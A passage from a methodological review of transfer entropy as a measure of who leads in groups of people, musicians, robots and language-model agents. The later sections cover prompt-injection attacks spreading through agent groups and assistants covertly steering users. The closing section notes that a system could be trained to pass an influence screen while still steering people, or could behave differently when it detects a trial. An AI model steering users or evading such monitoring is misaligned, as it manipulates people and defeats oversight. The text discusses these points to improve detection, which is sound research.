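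| Random share of timing, leader and follower | Larger from leader (radius 10) | Significantly larger from leader (radius 10) | Significantly larger from leader (radius 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% and 40% | 96% | 38% | 76% |
| 80% and 60% | 74% | 11% | 43% |
| 60% and 20% | 100% | 35% | 77% |
| 60% and 40% | 85% | 19% | 42% |
| 40% and 20% | 84% | 11% | 43% |

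Transfer entropy was therefore reliable only when the two programs behaved very differently. (The published significance results for the 80%–60% and 40%–20% pairs are identical at all 14 radii, so one set may be a copying error.) Using the larger radius detected more leaders but also produced more false positives. When both programs were 80% random, there was a significant difference in 44% of runs with the larger radius, compared with 8% with the smaller one. Takamizawa and Kawasaki sensibly used the smaller radius for people.

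Among the men, 61 of 96 sessions showed a significant direction. Nobody had assigned roles, so there was no correct answer to compare this with. The significance test shuffled each man's intervals, which also removed any gradual change of tempo. People's tempo drifts, unlike the programs', so the error rate for the men may be higher than 8%.

The questionnaires offer some support. About 75% of followers said they felt regret when the rhythms didn't match and happiness when they did, while about 40% of leaders said they did not. Leaders also scored higher on a questionnaire about systemizing, the tendency to analyse patterns and rules (p < 0.01). But each man took part in eight sessions and seems to have been counted several times in the test, which would make the p-value too small.

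These answers suggest that the "leader" was often just the man who paid less attention to his partner. That fits the definition of a leader as someone who influences others more than others influence them. But the instructions told both men to follow, so some of these leaders may have been worse at the task.

### Steering a ball together

*Tilting Together* (2020) describes two experiments in which pairs of people kept a virtual ball moving clockwise around a track on a tablet. Each person moved one finger up and down to tilt the tablet along one axis, so neither could steer the ball alone. The best way to keep it on the track was to move a quarter of a cycle apart.

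In the first experiment, 50 pairs followed a circle for 15 one-minute trials. In the second, 24 pairs followed a slowly rotating ellipse for 30 trials. The researchers had them swap seats every five trials because the ball always passed one player before the other, which could make the first player look like the leader. They calculated transfer entropy from the tilting of the two axes, using about 3,000 measurements per trial, and compared it with values from randomly re-paired players.

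Transfer entropy exceeded the values from re-paired data in every trial of the first experiment and in 26 of the 30 trials of the second. The sum over both directions rose with practice to about 0.25 bits. In the first experiment, 13 of the 50 pairs seemed to have a fairly consistent leader. In the second, the same player led from both seats in five of the 24 pairs.

The researchers identified these five pairs from plots, without a statistical test, and interpreted them as showing stable social roles. If leadership were pure chance, the same player would have the higher average in both seats in about half of all pairs, so five out of 24 is evidence of leadership only if the differences in those five were unusually clear. The experiment gives little evidence of a leader in the other 19 pairs.

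They also compared transfer entropy with performance, measured by how far the ball strayed from the track. In the first experiment, transfer entropy from the player in the first seat to the other accounted for about 20% of the variation in error between pairs. When net transfer entropy was large in either direction, performance was usually good, but when it was near zero, performance could be good or bad. The researchers conclude that clear roles help but are not necessary. Another explanation is that large net values and large errors were both rare, so few trials would have had both even if net transfer entropy and error were unrelated.

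The players' answers matched the measure only loosely. In the first experiment, 18% said they had led and 9% said their partner had. These answers correlated at 0.34 (p < 0.02) with the direction of net transfer entropy in the last third of the trials. In the second experiment this question gave no significant correlation, but players who received more information than they sent tended to rate their partner's help more highly (a correlation of 0.44, p < 0.04). Players answered three questions in each experiment, and a different one gave a significant correlation each time, so neither result is strong.

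People may be better judges of whom they follow than of who leads the group. In *Synchronization and leadership in string quartet performance*, Timmers, Endo and colleagues (2014) used lagged correlation to find whose timing depended on whose in repeated performances of a Haydn excerpt. The viola depended on the first violin, but the first violin depended on the cello. The players' reports of their own dependence matched these measurements fairly well, but when reporting on one another, they gave the conventional answer that the first violin leads.

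### A shared rhythm, slope or score

People who share a rhythm can seem to influence each other, as did the two players who copied a hidden third, but here the apparent influence can run in both directions at once. Suppose a pointer on a dial divided into four quarters advances by one quarter 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. One player reports whether the pointer is in the top or bottom half, and the other whether it is in the left or right half. They ignore each other, yet with one step of history, transfer entropy is 0.758 bits in each direction. This is because knowing both reports tells us which quarter the pointer is in, and therefore which player's report will change when it next advances.

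The two axes of the tablet are related in much the same way. As a pair gets better at keeping the ball on the circle, each player's tilt better predicts where the other is in the cycle. Some of the rise in transfer entropy with practice, and some of its relation to performance, may come from this rather than from the players responding more to each other. Re-pairing does not remove the effect, because players from different pairs are not moving the same ball. Swapping seats does not remove it either, because it corrects only for the advantage of sitting where the ball passes first.

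The terrain was the shared influence on the search teams. The curve that Hashimoto and colleagues fitted for sweep searches implies that people walk about 27% slower up a 10% slope than on flat ground. When a team reaches a hill, everyone slows down, and whoever reaches it first will seem to lead. As in the coin game, the shuffling test cannot rule this out. The tracks included elevation, so the researchers could have accounted for slope when calculating transfer entropy, but they did not.

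Takamizawa and Kawasaki did not use a metronome, so the two men in each pair had to find a tempo themselves. This ruled out an outside beat as a common cause of both men's timing.

A shared score gives musicians different parts to play. *Leadership dynamics in musical groups* applied Granger causality to head movements in videos of concerts. Influence ran from the players with the melody to those accompanying them, and was less one-directional when the parts were more equal. A player could therefore appear to lead only because the composer gave that player the melody. Chang and colleagues dealt with this by assigning the role of leader to different players.

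Another way to deal with a common cause is to record it. D'Ausilio, Badino and colleagues (2012), in *Leadership in Orchestra Emerges from the Causal Relationships of Movement Kinematics*, tracked the movements of both violinists and conductors. In performances that experts judged better, the conductor influenced the violinists more and the violinists were less coordinated with one another. With data from the violinists alone, an analyst might have mistaken the conductor's influence for influence among the violinists.

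*Information transfer during dyadic interactions in perceptual decision-making*, a conference abstract by Fiorenza and Wibral (2024), describes a task that separates the effect of the common cause, here a display of moving dots, from the partner's influence. Two players used joysticks to collect targets. The dots showed where each target was, and each player could also see how the other was moving the joystick. The study used a form of transfer entropy for several sources to estimate how much information came from the dots and how much from the partner. About 26% of pairs had a leader and a follower, and in 68% both players received information from each other. Pairs scored higher when more information came from the dots, and the model that best predicted the score left out the information from the partner.

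### Following someone by acting first

An animal that reacts to its leader moves after it, but people who want to move together often can't wait for the leader to move. Wood, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Creating a shared musical interpretation*, give the example of a musician who waits to hear the others slow down at the end of a phrase and is then too late to slow down with them. A good follower has to predict the leader's next move, and may even make it before the leader does.

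When a follower predicts the leader's moves, whether this misleads transfer entropy depends on where the prediction comes from. Suppose the leader repeats their previous move 90% of the time, and at each step the follower makes the move the leader is most likely to make. That is the leader's previous move, so the follower in effect copies the leader one step later. Transfer entropy is 0.469 bits from leader to follower and zero from follower to leader, which correctly identifies who leads.

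Now suppose the leader reads coin results from a fixed list that the follower has memorised. If both show each result at the same moment, transfer entropy is zero in both directions. If the follower shows each result one step early and remembers correctly 90% of the time, transfer entropy is 0.531 bits from follower to leader and zero from leader to follower. Someone using these values to identify the leader would choose the wrong one, because the follower is acting from memory instead of responding to what the leader has just done.

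If a follower responds to a signal that the researchers did not record, such as a glance or an intake of breath, the follower's measured movement may come before the leader's.

The violin recordings are the best control for anticipation, because a recording cannot respond to the violinist. If a violinist's playing helps to predict the recording, the reason must be anticipation, the shared sheet music or error. Granger causality was higher from the recording to the violinist than in the other direction, so anticipation did not reverse the result, even though the violinists played each tune eight times. Chang and colleagues reduced anticipation by choosing pieces that the quartets had not rehearsed, so the followers had little memory of how the leader would play.

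The other studies had no such control. On the tablet, both players could act ahead of time because the ball followed a regular path. In the search teams, a member who knew the plan could turn or slow down before the person who made the plan did.

### When everyone moves together

Wood and colleagues followed a professional quartet as it learned two unfamiliar pieces. The musicians played each piece eight times without talking to one another. Their sway became more similar from one performance to the next, while the average Granger causality between them fell. Wood and colleagues suggest that the players came to share an idea of how the music should go and so relied less on each other's signals.

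This may well be right, but the greater similarity could also lower Granger causality by itself. By Cattafesta and colleagues' formula for two variables, if the correlation between two players at the same moment rose from 0.5 to 0.6, Granger causality would fall by about 15% even if each player responded exactly as before. Wood and colleagues measured similarity alongside Granger causality, which shows that this could be happening but does not separate the two explanations. Their similarity measure also allowed for delays of up to one beat, so it cannot be used directly in the formula.

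As the violinists became familiar with the recordings they played along with, Granger causality from the recordings to the violinists fell, even though the recordings determined the timing throughout. A researcher who compared an early performance with a late one might have wrongly concluded that the violinists had stopped following.

A more direct solution is to disturb the group. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment by Badino and colleagues in which only the leader of a quartet knew about changes that the other players did not expect. Total Granger causality between the players rose after these changes. When the leader does something the others cannot predict, the leader's past again contains information that theirs lacks.

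Close synchrony also makes the search-team result harder to interpret. Members' speeds were highly correlated (median 0.78), so low transfer entropy in a team could mean either weak influence or very close following. One of the two teams with negligible transfer entropy had the lowest correlation of all six, which points to weak influence in that team.

The relation between coupling and success varies between studies. Chang and colleagues found that quartets rated their performances more highly when overall Granger causality was higher. In the quartet that Wood and colleagues followed, ratings rose over the first five or six performances while Granger causality fell, and the researchers found no significant relation between the two after controlling for the number of repetitions.

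### Leading the movement and choosing the goal

Most of these studies tested only who led the movement. In the tapping and tablet tasks, the experimenters had already set the goal. In the search teams, somebody presumably decided where to look, but walking speed does not show who. The quartets come closer to testing who set the goal as well as who led the movement, since a musician assigned to lead could shape how the piece should sound. But Chang and colleagues measured sway, not whose interpretation the group adopted. In the joystick task, the dots determined where the target was, and the players' choices were the movements themselves.

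Nakayama, Ruiz Marín and colleagues (2017), in *Plasticity in leader–follower roles in human teams*, measured the two kinds of leadership separately. Forty volunteers steered a boat along a map of a polluted canal in Brooklyn, together with a partner they believed was another person but was a computer program. At each of 20 locations, one partner had to label a photograph (tagging) and the other had to check the labels (validation). Tagging counted as leading and validation as following, because whoever tagged a location gave the other something to validate.

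One version of the program favored tagging and the other favored validation. When both tasks were available, the first chose tagging 70% of the time and the second chose it 10% of the time. Both versions chose where to go next from the available tasks, without responding to the person's moment-to-moment movements.

People paired with the program that preferred tagging tended to follow its choice of task (p = 0.001). Net transfer entropy between the boats' movements also ran from program to person, at 0.0026 bits (p = 0.026). With the program that preferred validation, neither kind of leadership was significant. Nakayama and colleagues conclude that people who followed their partner's choices also followed its movements.

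The movement result is fragile. They tried 59 time settings and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the p-value too small. Also, transfer entropy from person to program was 0.012 bits, close to the 0.015 bits from program to person. It should have been much lower, because the program did not respond directly to the person's movements. Some of the 0.012 bits may be estimation error, and some may reflect indirect influence, because the tasks available to the program depended on where the person had been.

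Nakayama and colleagues then paired the two programs with each other in 1,000 simulations. One mostly tagged and the other mostly validated, but net transfer entropy did not differ significantly from zero. They take this as confirmation that the measure detects only responses to movement, as they intended. But where the first program tagged also affected where its partner went, because tagging created the tasks its partner preferred. The calculation missed this influence because it covered only responses within a fraction of a second, and a partner might reach a tagged location many seconds later.

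The choice of task also mattered more for how many locations a pair completed. Pairs completed fewer with the program that prioritized tagging (9.1 on average, compared with 12.4), partly because it left many of the person's own tags unchecked. People who led more in the choice of task did better with the program that prioritized validation and worse with the tagging one. Net transfer entropy between the boats was not significantly related to the number of locations completed (p = 0.497).

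## Applying the method to groups of people and AI systems

The computer partner in the boat experiment followed fixed rules. Robots and assistants that learn can also adapt to people, and researchers have started to build influence into their training. They have done much less to test whether transfer entropy can identify who is leading when people work with these systems.

### A robot rewarded for responding

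In *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang, Croft and Burke (2026) used transfer entropy to train a robot to play a game in which two players approach each other along a corridor five squares wide. At each of five steps, a player moves forward and chooses to go left, right or straight on. Each player has a secret goal, either to meet the other player or to pass. Both players can succeed if their goals match, but only one can if they differ.

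The programs learned by trial and error over 30,000 games. Their reward was

reward = game score + φ × transfer entropy from the partner's past moves to the program's next move

A positive φ rewarded a program for responding to its partner, and a negative φ rewarded it for ignoring the partner. This transfer entropy runs from the person to the robot, so what Jiang, Croft and Burke call boosting influence makes the robot a better follower. They calculated the transfer entropy from the program's estimates of how good each move was, comparing the uncertainty of its next move with and without the partner's positions.

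In simulated games with matching goals, two ordinary programs (φ = 0) succeeded 63.5% of the time. Success rose to 77.0% when one had a positive φ and to 91.7% when both did. When both had a negative φ, they succeeded 49.7% of the time, no better than random moves.

The effect on people was smaller. In one experiment, 26 people played 100 rounds on a screen against each of three programs. When the goals matched, people succeeded more often with the responsive program than with the unresponsive one (p = 0.022), but none of the other five comparisons was significant. In a second experiment, 21 people walked towards a wheeled robot that used the responsive program for 80 rounds and the unresponsive one for another 80. The difference for matching goals was similar but not quite significant (p = 0.057), and for conflicting goals there was a small difference in the opposite direction.

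Jiang, Croft and Burke did not calculate transfer entropy from the recorded moves of people and robots, so their experiments do not test whether it can identify a leader. They also found that responsiveness can do harm. In a simulation of motorway driving, cars with a positive φ drove faster, followed the car in front more closely and crashed more often.

### AI teammates trained to steer a team

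Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained AI teammates for Overcooked-AI, a video game in which players share a kitchen and have to pass ingredients along to finish a dish. They used a measure of influence, but not transfer entropy:

influence = P(teammate follows up | situation and agent's action) − P(teammate follows up | situation)

Here a teammate "follows up" if, within a set number of steps, it takes the action expected to change the kitchen the most. Sheng and Paleja counted negative values as zero and averaged over all teammates.

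Like transfer entropy, this measure compares two predictions, one with the source and one without. But it covers only one kind of event, and an agent that makes a follow-up less likely has no influence by this definition. One advantage over measures calculated from animal tracks is that the agents choose their actions partly at random during training, so a change in what the teammate does next is closer to the result of an experiment.

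In a later stage of training, Sheng and Paleja used what they call steering, rewarding an agent when its team's play became more like that of the best teams in an earlier stage.

Thirty people tested the new agent, ten of them each playing with one AI teammate and twenty playing in pairs with one AI teammate per pair. Everyone played three kitchen layouts with the new agent and with agents from two earlier methods. For each team size, teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with either earlier agent in one layout. The averages were 251 points against 217 and 174 with one person, and 479 against 435 and 423 with two people.

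The teams did better, but these scores don't show that the agent steered anyone, since it could have helped by adapting to what people were already doing. Sheng and Paleja used their influence measure only in training, not in the games with people.

### Measuring influence in conversations

A conversation has no heading or speed to measure. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, deal with this by using a language model to estimate how predictable each message is. The model calculates the probability of a message twice, once with the whole preceding conversation and once with the source's messages hidden:

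semantic transfer entropy = average of [log₂ p(message | whole conversation) − log₂ p(message | conversation without the source)]

They divide the result by the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes.

In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 bits in the other direction. In 133 recorded counselling sessions, average transfer entropy from therapist to client was higher in the sessions experts had rated poor (1.62 bits) than in those rated good (0.76 bits). This makes sense because therapists in this kind of counselling are supposed to let the client lead.

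Questions may explain part of these results. "Would you like to donate?" makes both "yes" and "no" much more likely as the next message. An AI assistant that asks what the person wants would therefore score highly even if it then did exactly what the person said. Goodall and colleagues also found that persuaders' messages scored lower when they told personal stories, but the researchers do not take this as a sign that stories persuade less.

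The most relevant test used 3,000 conversations written by a language model. Two speakers began with opposing views, and the instructions made each of them either flexible or rigid in their thinking. In mixed pairs, transfer entropy was 0.51 bits from the flexible speaker to the rigid one and 0.45 bits in reverse. If the flexible speaker was the one who changed position, as the instructions suggest, net transfer entropy would identify that speaker as the leader. The difference was small, though, and the analysis did not measure whose opinion changed.

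Goodall and colleagues mention conversations between people and AI systems only as a future application. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, where they calculate transfer entropy from a robot's movements to the distance a person keeps from it while they talk. Transfer entropy peaked when the robot finished moving forward or began to back away. But a human operator drove the robot and spoke through it, and the study used only about 15 minutes of data in total, from six people. It also had no control condition in which the robot was unable to influence the person.

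### Groups of language-model agents

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with a known leader. It studied groups of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and exchange messages. In each attack, a harmful instruction entered the group and spread from one agent to others. *CASPIAN* used a version of conditional transfer entropy to find the agent where the instruction had started.

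Among the attacks it detected, the system picked the right agent 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the type of group and the set of attacks. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in a group of four. The system was less accurate at identifying the agent that passed the instruction on, getting it right 65% to 73% of the time.

Accounting for each target's own history in the influence calculation raised accuracy at detecting attacks (the area under the curve) from 0.80 to 0.91. Accuracy was 0.81 when the calculation used only the messages between agents, because influence also spread through shared memory and the tools the agents used. An analyst who has only a chat log would miss that influence.

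These groups contained no people, and the software recorded every channel. An attack also changes a group's behaviour abruptly, so its source should be easier to find than the source of slow, ordinary steering.

Other studies of language-model groups measure influence without transfer entropy. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) measures how far an agent's neighbours move in the same direction one round after it does, and subtracts the movement expected if the network had linked the agents differently. This subtraction works like surrogate data. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Riedl in which ten agents each proposed a number and tried to make the sum match a hidden target. That analysis tested whether the group coordinated as a whole and did not identify who led it.

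No published study seems to have checked transfer entropy against known steering in a group that includes both people and AI systems. The boat experiment comes closest, but its result for movement was fragile.

### How an AI partner differs from an animal

Two fish of the same species react at about the same speed, but an AI assistant may respond to a person's click within a tenth of a second, while the person takes several seconds to react to the assistant. If the analyst samples once a second, the click and the response usually fall into the same sample. The person's influence on the assistant then largely disappears from the calculation, while the assistant's slower influence on the person remains. Recording the order of events instead of sampling at fixed intervals avoids this problem.

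Software can also be much more regular than an animal. If an assistant recommends the same product 95% of the time and the person always buys what it recommends, transfer entropy cannot exceed 0.286 bits. If it recommends the same product every time, transfer entropy is zero, however many people buy the product because of the recommendation. The same thing happened with the robot that always swam clockwise. *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model* (2025) found that in simulated particles, transfer entropy from the influential particle was larger when its heading varied more.

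An assistant built on a language model can respond to something a person wrote fifty messages earlier, or in a previous session if it stores notes. The calculation must include a long history to cover such delays, but a conversation may have only 20 exchanges. By Kirkley's approximation, two unrelated series of 20 steps with two states each have an average transfer entropy of 0.07 bits with one step of history. With three steps, the approximation gives more than one bit, which exceeds the largest possible value, so the record is too short for that calculation. Goodall and colleagues avoid counting combinations by using a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, but their values then depend on that model.

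Pooling conversations from many users provides more data but causes the same problem as joining the records of different pairs of bats. Each pair of user and assistant has its own topics and style, and these differences between pairs can look like influence between a user and an assistant.

It is also harder to decide what to measure in a text than in a movement track, because one party may determine the topic while the other determines the tone. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compared how language models behaved when talking to a different model and to a copy of themselves. One model, Claude Haiku, drew its partners towards its use of bold type and its way of ending conversations. More generally, a model could shape the form of a conversation without determining its topic.

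An AI system may be guided by things the analyst can't see, such as company instructions that its users never read. If an employer gives a worker and an assistant the same instructions, the assistant will usually act on them first and appear to lead the worker. If a company tells an assistant to promote a product, the assistant may really influence the customer, but the company chose the goal. Copies of the same language model also tend to respond alike to the same event, so a faster copy can seem to lead a slower one.

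Published reports often omit who could see what information. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 86 papers on people working with AI and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI system's output. Even a complete record of who could see what would not show who influenced whom. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) treats visibility and influence separately because language-model agents attend to only a few of the sources available to them.

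Both partners may also change during the record, which can badly mislead a standard test. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) calculated transfer entropy between learning programs from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. All the programs acted mostly at random at first and less so later. Compared with shuffled data, transfer entropy was significant for every pair in one game and for 99.95% of pairs in another.

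Shuffling led to false positives because it removed the gradual change that the two programs had in common. When Papadopoulos and Psannis shuffled the data only within short blocks of training time, which preserves that change, false positives fell to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the 5% that the test allows. With four learners in the first game, the rate was still 9.8%, and neither of the other two remedies they compared brought it down to 5%. The same kind of error could occur when a person learns a task with an assistant that is adapting to that person.

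Unlike a fish, an AI system can be in exactly the same state twice, so an analyst can save a copy, show it a different message from the person and see whether its response changes.

### An assistant that acts first

Suppose a person flips a fair coin at the start of each round to choose between tea and coffee, then glances at the matching tin. A kitchen robot sees the glance, guesses the choice correctly 90% of the time, and fetches a tin before the person moves. The record includes only which tin the robot fetched and which drink the person made.

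Transfer entropy from robot to person is

1 − H(0.9) = 0.531 bits

The transfer entropy from person to robot is zero, because the last drink does not help predict the next coin flip. The measure therefore identifies the robot as the leader, although the person decided everything. This is the same error as with the follower who had memorised the leader's list, but a good assistant would cause it all the time. If the robot guessed correctly 99% of the time, the transfer entropy from robot to person would rise to 0.919 bits.

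To find out who is leading, an experimenter can make the robot fetch a tin at random. If the person ignores the robot, transfer entropy from robot to person falls to zero. If the person makes whatever the robot brings, it stays high. The experimenter can also have the person write down each choice before the robot moves, then calculate transfer entropy conditional on that choice. The table gives transfer entropy from robot to person in bits.

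| What the person does | Robot guesses as usual | Robot fetches at random | Robot guesses as usual, choice known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the chosen drink | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts a wrong tin one time in five | 0.598 | 0.029 | 0.069 |
| Always makes what the robot fetched | 1 | 1 | 0.469 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. In ordinary use, a person who sometimes gives in to the robot looks almost the same as one who never does (0.598 against 0.531 bits). The random trials separate them only slightly. The drink would match the tin in 60% of rounds instead of 50%, and an experimenter would need about 200 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

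### A test procedure

The animal studies suggest how to test for a leader in a mixed group of people and AI systems. An analyst should begin with test sessions in which it is already known who leads, if anyone. In some, the AI assistant follows a preset script whatever the person does. In others, it only carries out the person's instructions. In a third set, the two work on unrelated tasks. The test records should be as short as those from the real sessions and be analyzed with the same settings.

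These sessions measure the method's error rate, so the analyst can avoid using it if it does not work for this task. They would show, for instance, whether the assistant appears to lead only because its behaviour depends on a longer stretch of its own past than the person's does. Groups of language models with elected leaders, like those in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), could provide a cheap first trial, but the analyst would still have to repeat it with people.

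The method's error rate may differ between kinds of groups. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts the teams in 53 papers into five types, which differ in features such as who leads and how much members depend on each other's work. A method that works for one person with an adviser could fail in a group where everyone shares the same tasks.

Next, the analyst should break the link from the person to the AI system, for example by replaying output from an earlier session to a new person. The AI system produced that output without observing the new person, so anticipation of what this person will do cannot explain any transfer entropy from the system. The shared task could still explain the transfer entropy, because both sessions may follow the same course. Randomising the output rules out that explanation too.

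In a conversation, replayed or random replies would soon stop making sense. The assistant could instead draft two reasonable replies at each turn and show the person one of them at random. The random choice does not depend on the person's plans or on anything else the person and the assistant have in common. If the choice helps to predict what the person does next, the assistant's reply must have influenced the person. This test misses any influence that the two drafts share, such as when both recommend the same product. To detect that influence, the analyst has to compare people who used the assistant with people who did not.

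Analysts can also run the assistant as usual and record what it would have done, but hide its output from the person. Any transfer entropy from assistant to person then comes from prediction, a common cause or estimation error. In the kitchen example it would still be 0.531 bits, so the same value in ordinary use would not be evidence of influence.

The analyst next creates surrogate pairs by matching each person with an assistant's output from another session, at the same stage of the same task. This guards against the upward error that short records cause, and against rhythms and gradual changes that all sessions share. It does not rule out a cause specific to one pair, such as a document both had read. When there are few sessions, the analyst can instead shuffle the data within short blocks of time, but Papadopoulos and Psannis found that this can hide a real influence that builds up slowly.

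The analyst can deal with causes specific to a session by recording them and conditioning on them. For an AI system, these include its instructions, the documents it has read, its stored notes and the events in the task. For people, they include goals, which the analyst can ask them to state beforehand. As with animals, this rules out only the causes that somebody thought to record.

The analyst should also try several variables and lags. In the closed-loop fish experiments, a replica could lead a fish in depth while following it across the tank. An AI assistant might likewise choose the wording of a report while the person chooses its conclusions. Testing several variables and lags shows whether a result applies to only one variable or depends on an arbitrary delay. The analyst has to choose the variables and lags in advance and correct for the number tested.

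The procedure must be able to return "no leader found", because one member of a group always has the highest net transfer entropy, even if nobody influences anyone. The analyst should name a leader only if the lead is larger than the leads in the surrogate pairs and the influence persists when the AI system's output is random. The procedure should also be able to report mutual influence, which was the result for most pairs in the joystick task.

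### Using transfer entropy as a screen

Few organisations could run all these trials on every group. An analyst can calculate transfer entropy from existing records, without disturbing anyone, and can use it to detect links that nobody thought to look for. Venkatesh and colleagues report that their method added less than 1% to the running time of the agents it monitored. An analyst could use such a measure to decide which sessions to follow up with an experiment.

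A screen can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose an assistant steers people in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and the measure flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 135 conversations, 40 of which involve steering. Steering would therefore occur in about 30% of the flagged conversations, compared with 5% of the whole set, so an analyst would read far fewer conversations for each case found. But about 70% of the flags would be false, so a flag alone would not be proof of steering. These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for people working with AI systems.

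The measure's systematic errors are stronger reasons not to rely on it. An assistant that predicts people well looks like one that controls them, so as assistants improve, false alarms should become more common in the sessions where the assistant is most helpful. The screen would also miss an assistant that always pushes everyone in the same direction.

Developers could also train a system to pass a transfer entropy test. Jiang, Croft and Burke showed that a program can learn to raise or lower a transfer entropy when its reward depends on it. Their reward used the transfer entropy from person to robot, but a developer could penalise the transfer entropy from robot to person in the same way. The system might then influence people less, or it might influence them just as much through constant pressure or over delays longer than the analyst tests. Randomised trials would also be vulnerable if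 the system could tell when it was in one, but that is hard to tell if a coin toss decides which of its replies to send after it has written them.

Once an analyst has randomised the assistant's replies, transfer entropy is no longer essential. Counting how often people's choices change with the reply is a more direct test of whether the assistant influences them, and it requires fewer assumptions.
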